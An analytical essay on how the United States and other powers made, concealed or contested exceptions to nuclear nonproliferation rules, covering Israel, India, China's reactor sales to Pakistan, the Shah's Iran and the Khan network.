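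Under similar conditions, the model also allows a worse outcome, in which the observer distrusts silence from the start and arms without any news of a violation, so the enforcer has no reason to hide violations. In an informal extension to repeated play, Carnegie and Carson argue that the observer picks up hints about the suspect in each round until silence no longer reassures it. They conclude that an enforcer free to hide violations prevents more proliferation in the short run but becomes less credible over time.

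They suggest that a monitor with less freedom to stay silent, such as an international organization, might ease the problem. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, adds that such bodies can use sensitive intelligence without releasing it if they have good confidentiality systems. This is a middle option between silence and full publicity, but a friendly state that refuses inspection would have little reason to accept it.

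### Thirteen programs in the declassified record

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on secret weapons programs since the NPT opened for signature, using declassified American papers where they could. They asked whether officials expected each state to yield and how likely officials thought other states were to follow. They counted Iraq twice because American policy changed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

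| | High risk that others would follow | Low risk that others would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlikely to yield** | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Publicized: Brazil, Argentina |
| **Likely to yield** | Publicized: South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Publicized: Libya, Algeria |

By their coding, all thirteen cases fit the model. The papers on Israel show officials reasoning much as it predicts. Kissinger doubted that Washington could stop Israel, and State Department planners warned in a memo that a known Israeli capability would make other technically able countries more likely to choose the bomb and less likely to sign the NPT. Officials expected some news to leak, but hoped that secrecy would delay other countries by at least five to ten years.

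Washington was just as pessimistic about changing Brazil's nuclear policy, and a Brazilian embassy representative said that his country knew how to resist American pressure. But Washington did not hide Brazil's program, because it saw less danger in publicity. Argentina was the country most likely to follow Brazil, but the two had held nuclear talks on and off since 1967, and neither thought the other meant to build weapons. American pressure also annoyed both governments enough to bring them closer together.

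A simpler explanation is that Washington hid its friends' programs and exposed everyone else's. Carnegie and Carson reply that Washington hid the programs of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and publicized those of South Korea and Taiwan, which were close partners. Their reply depends on a broad definition of publicity that includes confidential talks with other governments and authorized leaks to newspapers. American officials avoided criticizing South Korea and Taiwan openly, but spoke privately to suppliers and briefed reporters anonymously. Both countries therefore received some discretion, though much less protection than Israel.

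Several of the concealed cases are less clear than the table makes them look:

- **India.** Everyone knew about the 1974 explosion. What Washington kept to itself was its judgment that India would probably go on to build weapons. The model's observer cannot see the violation at all, so it does not describe Pakistan's position well.
- **South Africa.** In 1977 Washington publicly took credit for stopping a test. It turned to concealment later, as cooperation with Moscow broke down.
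- **Pakistan.** Carnegie and Carson say that Washington chose concealment before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but also that it did not try to hide the program before 1980. The Reagan administration later kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, long after it knew otherwise, because the truth would have triggered aid sanctions. They accept that their theory is only part of the explanation.
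- **Iraq.** American officials wanted more trade and better relations with Baghdad in the 1980s, which gave them another reason to say nothing.

The result also depends on how each program is dated. Carnegie and Carson treat the nonproliferation rules as fragile from 1968 to 1978, so any program they assign to those years counts as high risk. They place Brazil in the more stable period that followed, although the United States began pressuring it in the late 1970s. If Brazil were dated earlier, their best contrasting case could become an exception to their pattern.

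Leaks are a different problem. *The New York Times* reported Israel's capability in 1970, within a year of the bargain, and Carnegie and Carson find no evidence that officials authorized the story. In April 1991, a newspaper revealed a reactor in Algeria while officials were still deciding what to do. Washington then shared its intelligence with seven other governments, but nobody can know whether it would have done so without the leak.

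The documents are good evidence that American officials feared other countries would imitate Israel or South Africa, and that they sometimes kept quiet for that reason. They are much weaker evidence that silence worked, since that would require showing that some country went without nuclear weapons because it was unsure whether Israel or South Africa had them.

### Conditions that favor each form

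The model compares silence with exposure followed by punishment. A formal exemption instead exposes the program and permits it, so it does not reassure a threatened neighbor, and it shows everyone else that the penalty can be lifted. An exemption makes most sense when secrecy has already failed, as it had for India after the 1998 tests, and when the friendly state wants something that only a change in the law can provide. The enforcing power can then offer that change in exchange for inspections.

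A tacit understanding is more useful than a legal exemption when outsiders are still unsure about a program, at least one of them would arm if it were sure, and the friendly state needs nothing that requires a public change in the law. Israel in 1969 came close to meeting these conditions, although its neighbors already suspected a great deal. If the friendly state is likely to yield to pressure, as South Korea was in 1975, the enforcing power has no reason to offer either arrangement.

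Israel's position in 2026 fits neither set of conditions well. Its neighbors no longer have much doubt that it has nuclear weapons. But because Israel stays silent, they avoid an official declaration they might feel forced to answer, and Washington avoids a decision about sanctions. An exemption like India's would require Israel to admit to its weapons. Israel strongly opposes any change in its policy of silence, according to Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

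## Preparing for rivals to claim the same exception

The NSG's waiver of September 2008 named only India. The next month, China agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which the group's rules did not allow. A counter-exemption occurs when a rival power gives its own friend similar treatment and cites the first exception as justification. China's sales to Pakistan are close to a counter-exemption, but China officially defended them by citing older agreements.

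### How China kept selling

China began building a reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, in the early 1990s. It signed a contract for a second on 5 May 2004, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided whether to admit it. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) explains that the contract was exempt from the group's full-scope safeguards rule because it predated China's membership. This kind of exemption is called "grandfathering".

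When China joined the group, it apparently told members that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond those two, and listed the goods it still owed under the old agreement. This account, in Arms Control Wonk's *Moving forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (2011), comes from people who were present and spoke to Mark Hibbs, a journalist who later joined the Carnegie Endowment. The group meets in confidence, so outsiders cannot check the list.

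The October 2008 agreement added units 3 and 4. China said little about it, and Hibbs found one of the first official-looking confirmations in March 2010, on a display panel at an industry exhibition in Beijing. That June, a State Department spokesman said the sale appeared to go beyond what the group had accepted in 2004. According to Oneindia (2010), China's foreign ministry replied that the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and in line with both countries' obligations. This did not answer the objection, because inspecting only the reactors China supplied fell short of full-scope safeguards.

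Beijing also changed its legal argument. Ashley Tellis wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2010 that Chinese officials were privately citing a 1980s contract. In September the foreign ministry said the reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement.

Other members did little about it. At the group's annual meeting in New Zealand in June 2010, several governments asked China to explain, and Chinese officials said vaguely that their exports would follow the guidelines. The closing statement, quoted in Pant's *Zardari in Beijing* (2010), reaffirmed "the value of ongoing consultation and transparency." An American official told Congress in July that Washington would vote against an exemption for China, but according to NTI, China never asked for one. Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* reported that the IAEA's board, which included India, unanimously approved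 inspections for the two reactors.

| Reactors | Agreed | China's position on the NSG rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 and 2 | Early 1990s; May 2004 | Contracts predate membership; Washington accepts this | Running |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | October 2008 | An earlier agreement covers them | Running |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | 2013 | Same | Running |
| Chashma 5 | June 2023 | Same | Under construction |

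Chashma 5 is a $4.8 billion project. Construction began at the end of 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan* (2026). The IAEA's board unanimously approved inspections for it on 4 March 2026, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expects it to be running by 2030, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors Approves Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Workers had installed the inner dome of the containment building by November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026). The reactor uses the Hualong One design, which China first exported to Karachi. China's argument therefore stretches an agreement from 2003 or earlier to cover a type of reactor it first sold abroad a decade later. Washington still accepts only the first two Chashma units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*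 (2026).

### Whether the Indian waiver caused the sales

The timing suggests that the American exception for India encouraged China to sell Pakistan more reactors. According to Hibbs's *The Breach* (2010), Pakistan had wanted Chashma units 3 and 4 since 2004, but China held back until foreign companies were preparing to sell to India. China could have blocked India's waiver in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but let it through while telling the group that it supported "non-discrimination." Hibbs thought China could reasonably expect Washington to return the favor. *Nuclear Chickens Come Home to Roost in South Asia* (2013), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, also traces China's "sense of freedom" to the American deal.

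But China had strong reasons to sell to Pakistan anyway. It had cooperated with Pakistan on civil nuclear power since 1987 (Huang, *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan*, 2023) and had also helped its weapons program. China signed the contract for Chashma 2 more than a year before Bush and Singh announced their deal, so it was already shielding sales to Pakistan from the group's rules. Its nuclear companies saw Pakistan as a "springboard" to other export markets, Hibbs said in China Daily's *Pakistan and China move closer in nuclear embrace* (2010). China also didn't need the Indian waiver to think of grandfathering, since Russia had used the same argument for the Kudankulam reactors it was building in India under a 1988 agreement. Even the pause after 2004 may have been partly commercial, because Chashma 2 did not open until 2011.

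Chinese statements also fit the second reading better. The foreign ministry's recorded defense in 2010 cited the 2003 agreement, although an opinion column on the Indian news site Rediff (2013) asserts that Beijing openly linked the sales to India's exemption. The ministry had good reason to cite the agreement, since asking for an exemption like India's would have conceded that the agreement did not cover the new reactors and would have given every other member a veto.

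The waiver was more useful to China as political protection, because any American diplomat who complained about Chashma had to explain why India was different. Washington also had other reasons to avoid a fight in 2010. It wanted China to vote for sanctions on Iran, help with North Korea and let its currency strengthen. Curtis and Hamisevicz (2010), in *U.S. Should Block China–Pakistan Nuclear Reactor Deal*, blamed the Obama administration for going easy on Beijing and said the Bush administration had actively discouraged Chinese help to Pakistan. Yet China and Pakistan made the October 2008 agreement while Bush was still president.

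The waiver probably brought units 3 and 4 forward and made other governments less willing to object. It explains the later sales less well. China agreed to build at Karachi in 2013 and added Chashma 5 in 2023, though India had received no comparable new concession. By then China had its own precedent, having already ignored the rule once with almost no consequences.

### Why sellers undo controls

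Eliza Gheorghe offers a more general explanation in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She divides the nuclear trade into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters," the great powers that try to restrict what suppliers sell. Suppliers mainly want market share. Each knows that a customer it turns away can go to a competitor, so a buyer can demand better technology, lower prices and looser conditions. The buyer can do this even when it is talking to only one supplier, because both sides know there are others.

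The buyer's options multiply quickly as sellers enter the market. Gheorghe calculates that if *r* of *n* suppliers bid at a time, a buyer can choose among *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!) groups of competing bidders. Ten suppliers bidding four at a time make 210 groups, but if four of the ten agreed not to sell, only 15 would remain. The formula shows why each additional seller matters, though it exaggerates a real buyer's choices, since few countries could run even a handful of such contests.

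The great powers' ability to restrain this competition depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. Gheorghe expects control to work best under a single dominant power and worst under several, which implies more proliferation as power spreads among several states. She counts seven new nuclear-armed states between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, and two between 1975 and 1990, after relations had improved. From 1991 to 2014, with the United States dominant, one country acquired the bomb and one gave it up. The pattern fits her theory, but ten cases are too few to test it well, and the slowdown may have occurred because the countries that most wanted a bomb built theirs first.

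China's reactor sales to Pakistan at Chashma fit Gheorghe's account of sellers. China's reactor industry was looking for customers, and other suppliers would not sell to Pakistan. But Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, and the reactors are under inspection, so the sales weakened a trade rule without creating a new nuclear-armed state. The theory explains the 2008 waiver for India less well. The United States was still the dominant power, the position in which Gheorghe expects it to restrain the market most effectively, yet it used its influence to open the market. Coe and Vaynman's argument about matching exceptions helps here because, in that argument, restraint is a bargain between rivals that either can undo.

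### The contest over membership

India could buy reactors under the waiver without joining the NSG, but membership would give it a vote on the rules and bring prestige. Dalton, Kassenova and Williams (2016), in *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order*, found that India, Pakistan and similar states tended to see membership in export control groups as a more legitimate sign of status than nuclear weapons.

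Because the Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could keep the other out. Toby Dalton therefore concluded at a seminar in Beijing that both would need the same criteria, path and timing, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2011). China's public position was stricter. When asked in June 2015 about Pakistan's hopes of joining, a foreign ministry spokesperson called NPT membership a crucial standard for new members, according to GPS Daily's *China reaffirms NPT state status "crucial" for NSG membership* (2015). That standard kept both countries out, so it protected Pakistan from an Indian veto. But it was inconsistent with China's sale of reactors to Pakistan, which was outside the treaty.

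India and Pakistan formally applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group a week apart in May 2016. The group's meeting in Seoul that June admitted neither. At the end of the year Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group who later became head of the IAEA, circulated a draft with nine general commitments for applicants outside the NPT. One was that an applicant, once admitted, would not block the other. Pakistan objected that the list described what India had already done for its waiver, which would make it an exception for India written as a general rule. The deadlock has kept both countries out.

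### Requests from Washington's friends

Friends of the enforcing power can also cite an exception. The later requests come from NPT members without nuclear weapons, so none of these states is asking for what India received. Each wants technology that Washington has usually withheld.

Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Comprehensive safeguards agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while it fuels a submarine, but no country had used this provision before. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and its partners are to deliver sealed reactors that never need refueling. China has objected at the IAEA since 2021 that the plan spreads bomb material. President Trump backed the project in October 2025, and the first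 American submarine is due in the early 2030s.

South Korea asked next, and in October 2025 Trump approved its plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement in November, the two governments promised to work on ways of getting the fuel. Washington also said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, though it had blocked Seoul's purchase of a reprocessing plant fifty years earlier. North Korea warned of a "nuclear domino" effect. It has nuclear weapons itself and is a poor judge of the matter, but South Korean enrichment would shorten the time Seoul needed to build a bomb.

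Saudi Arabia has resisted giving up enrichment in exchange for American reactors. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they had finished negotiating a nuclear agreement, without saying whether the kingdom could enrich uranium. A concession would also affect the United Arab Emirates, which renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington but can ask for new terms if another country in the Middle East gets better ones. A refusal, however, might lead the Saudis to seek help elsewhere. As of May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing press reports that China was helping them build facilities for possible uranium production. That gives Riyadh the kind of bargaining power Gheorghe describes.

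These requests resemble each other, but the Indian waiver did not obviously cause any of them. Australia's submarines are the closer precedent for South Korea's, and Saudi Arabia has long cited Iran's enrichment as a reason for its own.

### Rules open to any state

In 2011 Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich proposed in *A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan* that the NSG replace exceptions for named states with conditions that any state without full-scope safeguards could try to meet. The list Dalton presented in Beijing started with the promises India had made and added treaties on nuclear safety and terrorism, peer reviews of reactors, and restraint in producing bomb material. To win over China, the three suggested letting it license foreign reactor technology, which could earn it more from exports than selling Pakistan two outdated reactors.

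The conditions would have given Pakistan a reason to change its conduct and other governments a standard for judging China's sales. But they would also have made public the terms on which a country could keep nuclear weapons and still trade, which is hard to justify to governments that gave up the option of having such weapons. Hibbs expected fierce opposition from people who regard the treaty's cutoff date as fixed.

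The harder problem is that strict conditions would have ruled out the original deal. India had refused to stop producing bomb material, so a rule requiring it to stop would have excluded India along with Pakistan. Without that rule, Pakistan could have qualified by copying India's promises, which few supporters of the Indian deal wanted. Washington avoided choosing between the two by making an exception for India by name.

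Smaller steps might still have helped. Hibbs thought much of the resentment among non-nuclear states would have faded if India had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in return for the waiver. When China moved ahead with its sale to Pakistan in 2010, he advised against expelling it from the NSG, because it would then be free to export without restraint. He wanted members to demand concessions in return for the sale, such as Pakistan agreeing to negotiate an end to producing bomb material or China helping to secure Pakistan's nuclear sites.

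The better opportunities came earlier. In 2004 the members could have required China to publish its list of remaining commitments to Pakistan before admitting it. In 2008 Washington needed China's consent for the waiver and could have asked it to confirm that list in writing. China might have refused, or demanded a waiver for Pakistan in return, but Washington would then have known what it would have to concede for its exception before committing itself.

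## Allowing for a change of ruler or a leak

In the summer of 1974, American officials were preparing to sell power reactors to Iran. Its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was one of Washington's closest partners in the Middle East, but State Department officials warned that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons to dominate the region. A revolution overthrew the Shah less than five years later. In Pakistan, enrichment technology leaked without a revolution, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the country's enrichment laboratory, sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

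Unlike Israel and India, Iran joined the NPT, signing it in 1968 and ratifying it in 1970. Washington was helping it with civil nuclear power and had no weapons program to excuse, but still had to consider what would remain in Iran if the friendship ended.

### The Shah's reactors

The United States and Iran signed a civil nuclear agreement in 1957 under Atoms for Peace (Nikou 2010, *Iran Primer*). Ten years later the United States supplied a five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran, along with hot cells and 5.58 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel. NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)* estimates that the reactor could produce up to 600 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate it would have taken more than 13 years to make the eight kilograms that inspectors assume is enough for a bomb. Brookings' *Sixty Years of "Atoms for Peace" and Iran's Nuclear Program* says the reactor sat idle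 for nearly a decade because Iran had too few people trained to run it.

In 1974 the Shah announced that he wanted 20 power reactors within 20 years. His new atomic energy organization arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to train Iranian engineers, and in 1976 the organization's budget rose from $31 million to $1 billion. He negotiated reactor deals with France and West Germany and hoped to buy eight more from the United States.

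The Shah's intentions were unclear. Soon after India's test in May 1974, a journalist asked whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, and he reportedly answered, "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think." Iranian officials denied that he had said it. In American papers from the period, published by the National Security Archive (2009), Pentagon officials observed that the planned reactors could produce enough plutonium for hundreds of weapons. Later in 1974, CIA analysts predicted that Iran would follow if other countries went ahead with weapons and the Shah was still alive in the 1980s with a full nuclear industry.

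Washington still wanted the sale, because a recession was approaching and the Shah was an ally and a major buyer of American arms. State Department officials looked for terms strict enough for Congress to accept but not so strict that the Shah would buy elsewhere. They decided to demand a veto over the reprocessing of any fuel the United States supplied. Under a directive that Kissinger signed in April 1975, Iran could improve its chances of approval by joining a multinational reprocessing plant. As a fallback, Washington would accept a plant in Iran if the foreign supplier took a full part in running it.

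The Shah complained that these terms conflicted with Iran's sovereignty and that the French and Germans "would never dream" of asking for them. In 1976 President Ford approved a different offer, called "buy-back," which let the United States take the spent fuel in exchange for money or fresh fuel. Iran would keep a right to reprocess as a last resort, but Kissinger meant to buy the fuel back every time so that Iran would never use that right.

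The Carter administration dropped buy-back and kept the veto. Its May 1978 draft agreement barred Iran from reprocessing or enriching American-supplied fuel without American consent. Spent fuel would stay in storage in Iran or the United States, or go elsewhere under internationally accepted arrangements. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Byrne and Burr, 2015) compares the draft with the 2015 nuclear deal. Officials initialed the agreement that summer, but Carter had not approved it when the Shah's government began to collapse, and the United States never delivered a power reactor.

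The papers show that proliferation did come up in the talks, although Kissinger said in 2005 that he did not think it had and called them a "commercial transaction". They also show that the veto had a large gap, because it covered only American-supplied fuel. In July 1976 Kissinger complained to West Germany's ambassador about Bonn's nuclear agreement with Iran, and the ambassador conceded that it did not prevent reprocessing there. American caution helped, but so did the timing of the revolution. If it had come ten years later, the new government might have inherited working reactors and European fuel that Washington had no right to control.

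### What the new government inherited

| | Where it came from | Part in the later program |
|---|---|---|
| **In place by 1979** | | |
| Trained engineers | Universities in the United States and Europe | Useful, but hard to measure |
| Research reactor and its fuel | United States | Small experiments; later a reason to enrich to 20 percent |
| Unfinished power reactors at Bushehr | West Germany | Electricity, after Russia completed one |
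| NPT membership | The Shah's government | A duty to accept inspections |
| **Acquired later** | | |
| Centrifuge drawings and parts | Khan's network | The basis of Iran's enrichment |
| Uranium conversion technology | China | Making the gas that centrifuges enrich |
| Design help for the Arak reactor | Russian organizations | A possible route to plutonium |

Iran told international inspectors that foreign companies left contracts worth about $10 billion unfulfilled after the revolution. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) records that one of these contracts, signed with an American company in 1976, was for a pilot plant to enrich uranium with lasers. In the 1980s Iran tried to complete Bushehr with companies from Argentina, France, Germany and Spain, and tried to buy research reactors from four countries, but these efforts failed. Iran says it then decided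 to buy enrichment technology on the black market.

Iran's prime minister endorsed the purchase in March 1987. According to the IAEA (2006), the sellers' offer included plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two kinds of uranium. Iran says it took only drawings and some parts of two machines. Larger deliveries followed between 1994 and 1996, mostly of goods Libya had ordered first. NTI's *Iran Nuclear Facilities* cites a reported price of $3 million for 500 unassembled centrifuges and related designs. The parts were so poor that in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of a better model, the P-2, as compensation.

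Even with this help, Iran did not successfully test a centrifuge until the end of the 1990s. By November 2007 it had installed nearly 3,000 at its Natanz plant.

Pakistan's technology therefore mattered much more to Iranian enrichment than America's did. Deccan Herald's *How the United States helped create Iran's nuclear program*, published during the 2025 war, calls the American reactor's importance symbolic, which is nearly right, although Iran used the reactor for undeclared reprocessing experiments between 1988 and 1992. In 2006 the Chicago Tribune's *U.S. provided nuke reactor and uranium* reported that the reactor's American fuel, which was weapons-grade uranium, was still in Iran and could help to make nuclear arms. The fuel was well short of the amount needed for a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* puts the amount needed for one or two weapons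 at about 50 kilograms.

The reactor had a larger effect indirectly. Argentina converted it to low-enriched fuel in 1987, but by 2009 that fuel was running out. A plan for Russia and France to supply more in exchange for Iranian uranium collapsed, and Iran began enriching to 20 percent, saying the reactor needed it. Enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

The effect of American training is harder to judge. The MIT program trained Iran's first group of professional nuclear engineers, but Iran told the IAEA that only three researchers did its early centrifuge work, from 1987 to 1993.

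### Iran since the strikes of 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

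American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and began another war. In June, American officials read journalists a draft memorandum of understanding with Iran. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and that Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A week later, the head of the IAEA said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the deal (Yamaguchi, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit sites under Iran-US deal*).

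Inspectors had still not been allowed into the damaged sites by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that Iran was "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which the Shah had started. Inspectors could not account for the uranium that Iran had enriched with technology it acquired after his fall.

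### Looking away from Pakistan

The Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as the law required for countries outside the NPT that started enrichment programs for weapons. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes Carter's attempt to reverse the program as unsuccessful. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington set its objections aside, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Congress agreed to waive the sanctions, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that Pakistan received about $600 million a year in American aid during the 1980s.

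President Reagan did set conditions. In July 1982 he sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear program (the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* has the papers). The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) lists the "red lines" that Reagan drew in 1982 and 1984. Pakistan was not to test or assemble a device, reprocess fuel, enrich uranium above 5 percent or transfer sensitive technology. The ban on transfers would have ruled out Khan's later sales.

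The 5 percent limit failed publicly in 1987. That July, American agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost flew to Islamabad and told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent. Zia laughed this off and said Washington "will have to accept my word."

Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to cut off aid to Pakistan under the Solarz amendment, a 1985 law against illegal nuclear purchases in the United States. The State Department feared that this would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez, and the same day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, which allowed aid to resume. In January he accepted that the Solarz amendment applied and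 then waived it. The State Department's intelligence bureau had just concluded that Pakistan's buying network could not exist without the government's "approval, protection, and funding."

An American paper quoted in Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* described "a stark choice" between accepting the program and ending the security relationship, but some officials and legislators saw options in between. Representative Jim Leach suggested a partial aid cut, because the Solarz amendment was so drastic that a waiver was "virtually inevitable." Norman Wulf of the arms control agency proposed withholding radar surveillance aircraft until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. Nobody tried either option, so their effect is unknown, but Reagan could have withheld the aircraft without closing the supply route to Afghanistan.

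### Khan's customers

Throughout the decade, Senator John Glenn warned that Pakistan's weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* describes how Khan turned the network that had supplied Pakistan into one that supplied others, keeping the same kinds of middlemen and companies and adding the products of his own laboratory.

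Iran was probably the first buyer, but Libya's purchases are better documented because it later opened its records. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the sequence:

- **1984:** Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, and Libya declined because it thought the work too demanding.
- **1989–91:** Libya bought information on an early centrifuge and considered it poor value.
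- **1997:** The network delivered 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more.
- **2000:** Libya received two advanced centrifuges, ordered 5,000 and later doubled the order.
- **2001–02:** The network supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

Libya never received the rotating parts for the advanced machines, and inspectors found no sign that it had worked on a weapon. It had bought much of what a program needs but lacked the skill to use it. Its suppliers operated in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland and Turkey.

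The evidence on North Korea is more limited. Pakistan was short of foreign currency in the mid-1990s, when it probably owed North Korea for missiles, and many accounts say it traded centrifuge technology for them. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, denied any transfer until he acknowledged it in his 2006 memoir. The Congressional Research Service cautioned that year that the scale of the trade and the government's role in it remained unclear.

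In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a German ship, the *BBC China*, carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons program that December. Khan confessed in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him at once and refused to let outsiders question him. Khan said a former army chief had approved the help to Iran. Musharraf maintained the government had known nothing, although some shipments had traveled on official cargo planes.

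The Arms Control Association article argues that American tolerance let Khan assemble everything he needed. That is persuasive for the 1980s, when Washington knew about many of his purchases and kept giving aid to the government behind them. But his largest known sales came after Washington cut off aid in 1990, once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Sanctions did not stop those sales, and Pakistan's shortage of money may have made them more attractive. Pressure would probably have done more good before Khan had a working plant and surplus machines to sell.

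### Terms that can survive the friendship

Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares American efforts in the 1970s involving Iran, South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil, and finds a mixed record. Washington did not consistently put nonproliferation first, and the countries' decisions often depended more on deeper trends than on American diplomacy. A supplier should therefore prefer protections that do not rely on its own future resolve or on the recipient's goodwill.

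Taking back fuel guards against a change of ruler, provided the supplier removes it regularly. A right to reclaim fuel after a revolution is of little use, because the new government would have to cooperate. Washington left its highly enriched uranium in Tehran and had no practical way to recover it after 1979. Buying back spent fuel would have removed it from Iran while the Shah was still in power.

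A ban on enrichment and reprocessing has a similar advantage if it keeps the plants from being built. A new ruler can repudiate a promise not to reprocess, but still needs years to build a plant unless a foreign supplier provides one, as France did for Israel. Iran had no such plant in 1979. But the ban has to cover every supplier, as the German agreement with the Shah showed.

Supplying material in stages limits how much a new government inherits if the old one falls. In 1977 Iran asked for 20.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for the Tehran reactor, although existing agreements set a ceiling of six kilograms. The State Department put the request on hold. If it had agreed, Iran could have held nearly 26 kilograms at the time of the revolution, about half the amount the Congressional Research Service gives as enough for one or two bombs. American regulators also had to review each fuel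 shipment separately.

Iran disliked this arrangement because it wanted "ironclad assurances" of supply. Its later history shows why the complaint deserved some attention, since a country that doubts its foreign fuel supply has a reason, or at least an excuse, to make its own. Staged deliveries work better if several suppliers back them up and the recipient loses fuel only if it breaks stated conditions.

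None of these measures would have stopped Khan. He sold drawings, parts and contacts, and the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design material, was in electronic form. Nobody can take back a copied file, and the same is true of a copied AI model. Reagan's condition against transfers was sensible, but it needed a way to check Pakistan's exports and a penalty Washington was willing to use. Washington was watching what Pakistan bought, and the same surveillance of middlemen and shipping could have given early warning of what it sold.

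## Judging whether the exceptions weakened the rules

Critics of the American bargains with Israel in 1969 and India in 2008 warned that the deals would weaken the nuclear rules. If they were right, more countries should afterward have started weapons programs, withdrawn from the NPT, or refused stricter inspections, and more suppliers should have sold what the rules forbid. Supporters, especially of the Indian deal, expected a state that accepted some of the rules to help enforce them, in which case Israel and India should have made it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

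### What happened after each exception

Comparing today's nine nuclear-armed states with the 15 to 25 that Kennedy warned of in 1963 may help in judging the rules as a whole, but it cannot show what two exceptions did to them. People who think the rules have held up usually make this comparison. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, called the low number remarkable at an event described in Russia Matters' *Belfer Center's Inaugural Carnesale Convenings Probe the Future of Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2026). But Kennedy was describing a fear, and he spoke before the treaty existed. Four countries had tested a bomb by then. Israel, India and Pakistan are three of the five that have joined them since, and Washington came to accept the weapons of all three.

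The separate predictions are more useful.

| Prediction | After 1969 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| **If exceptions weaken the rules** | | |
| More weapons programs | Many in the 1970s, fewer later | None known |
| Withdrawals from the NPT | North Korea, in 2003 | None |
| Refusals of stricter inspection | Egypt, citing Israel | Some, but many more acceptances |
| Suppliers breaking ranks | France nearly sold South Korea a plutonium plant | China sold Pakistan more reactors |
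| **If exceptions strengthen the rules** | | |
| The excused state helps enforce them | Israel bombed other countries' reactors | India followed the export rules |

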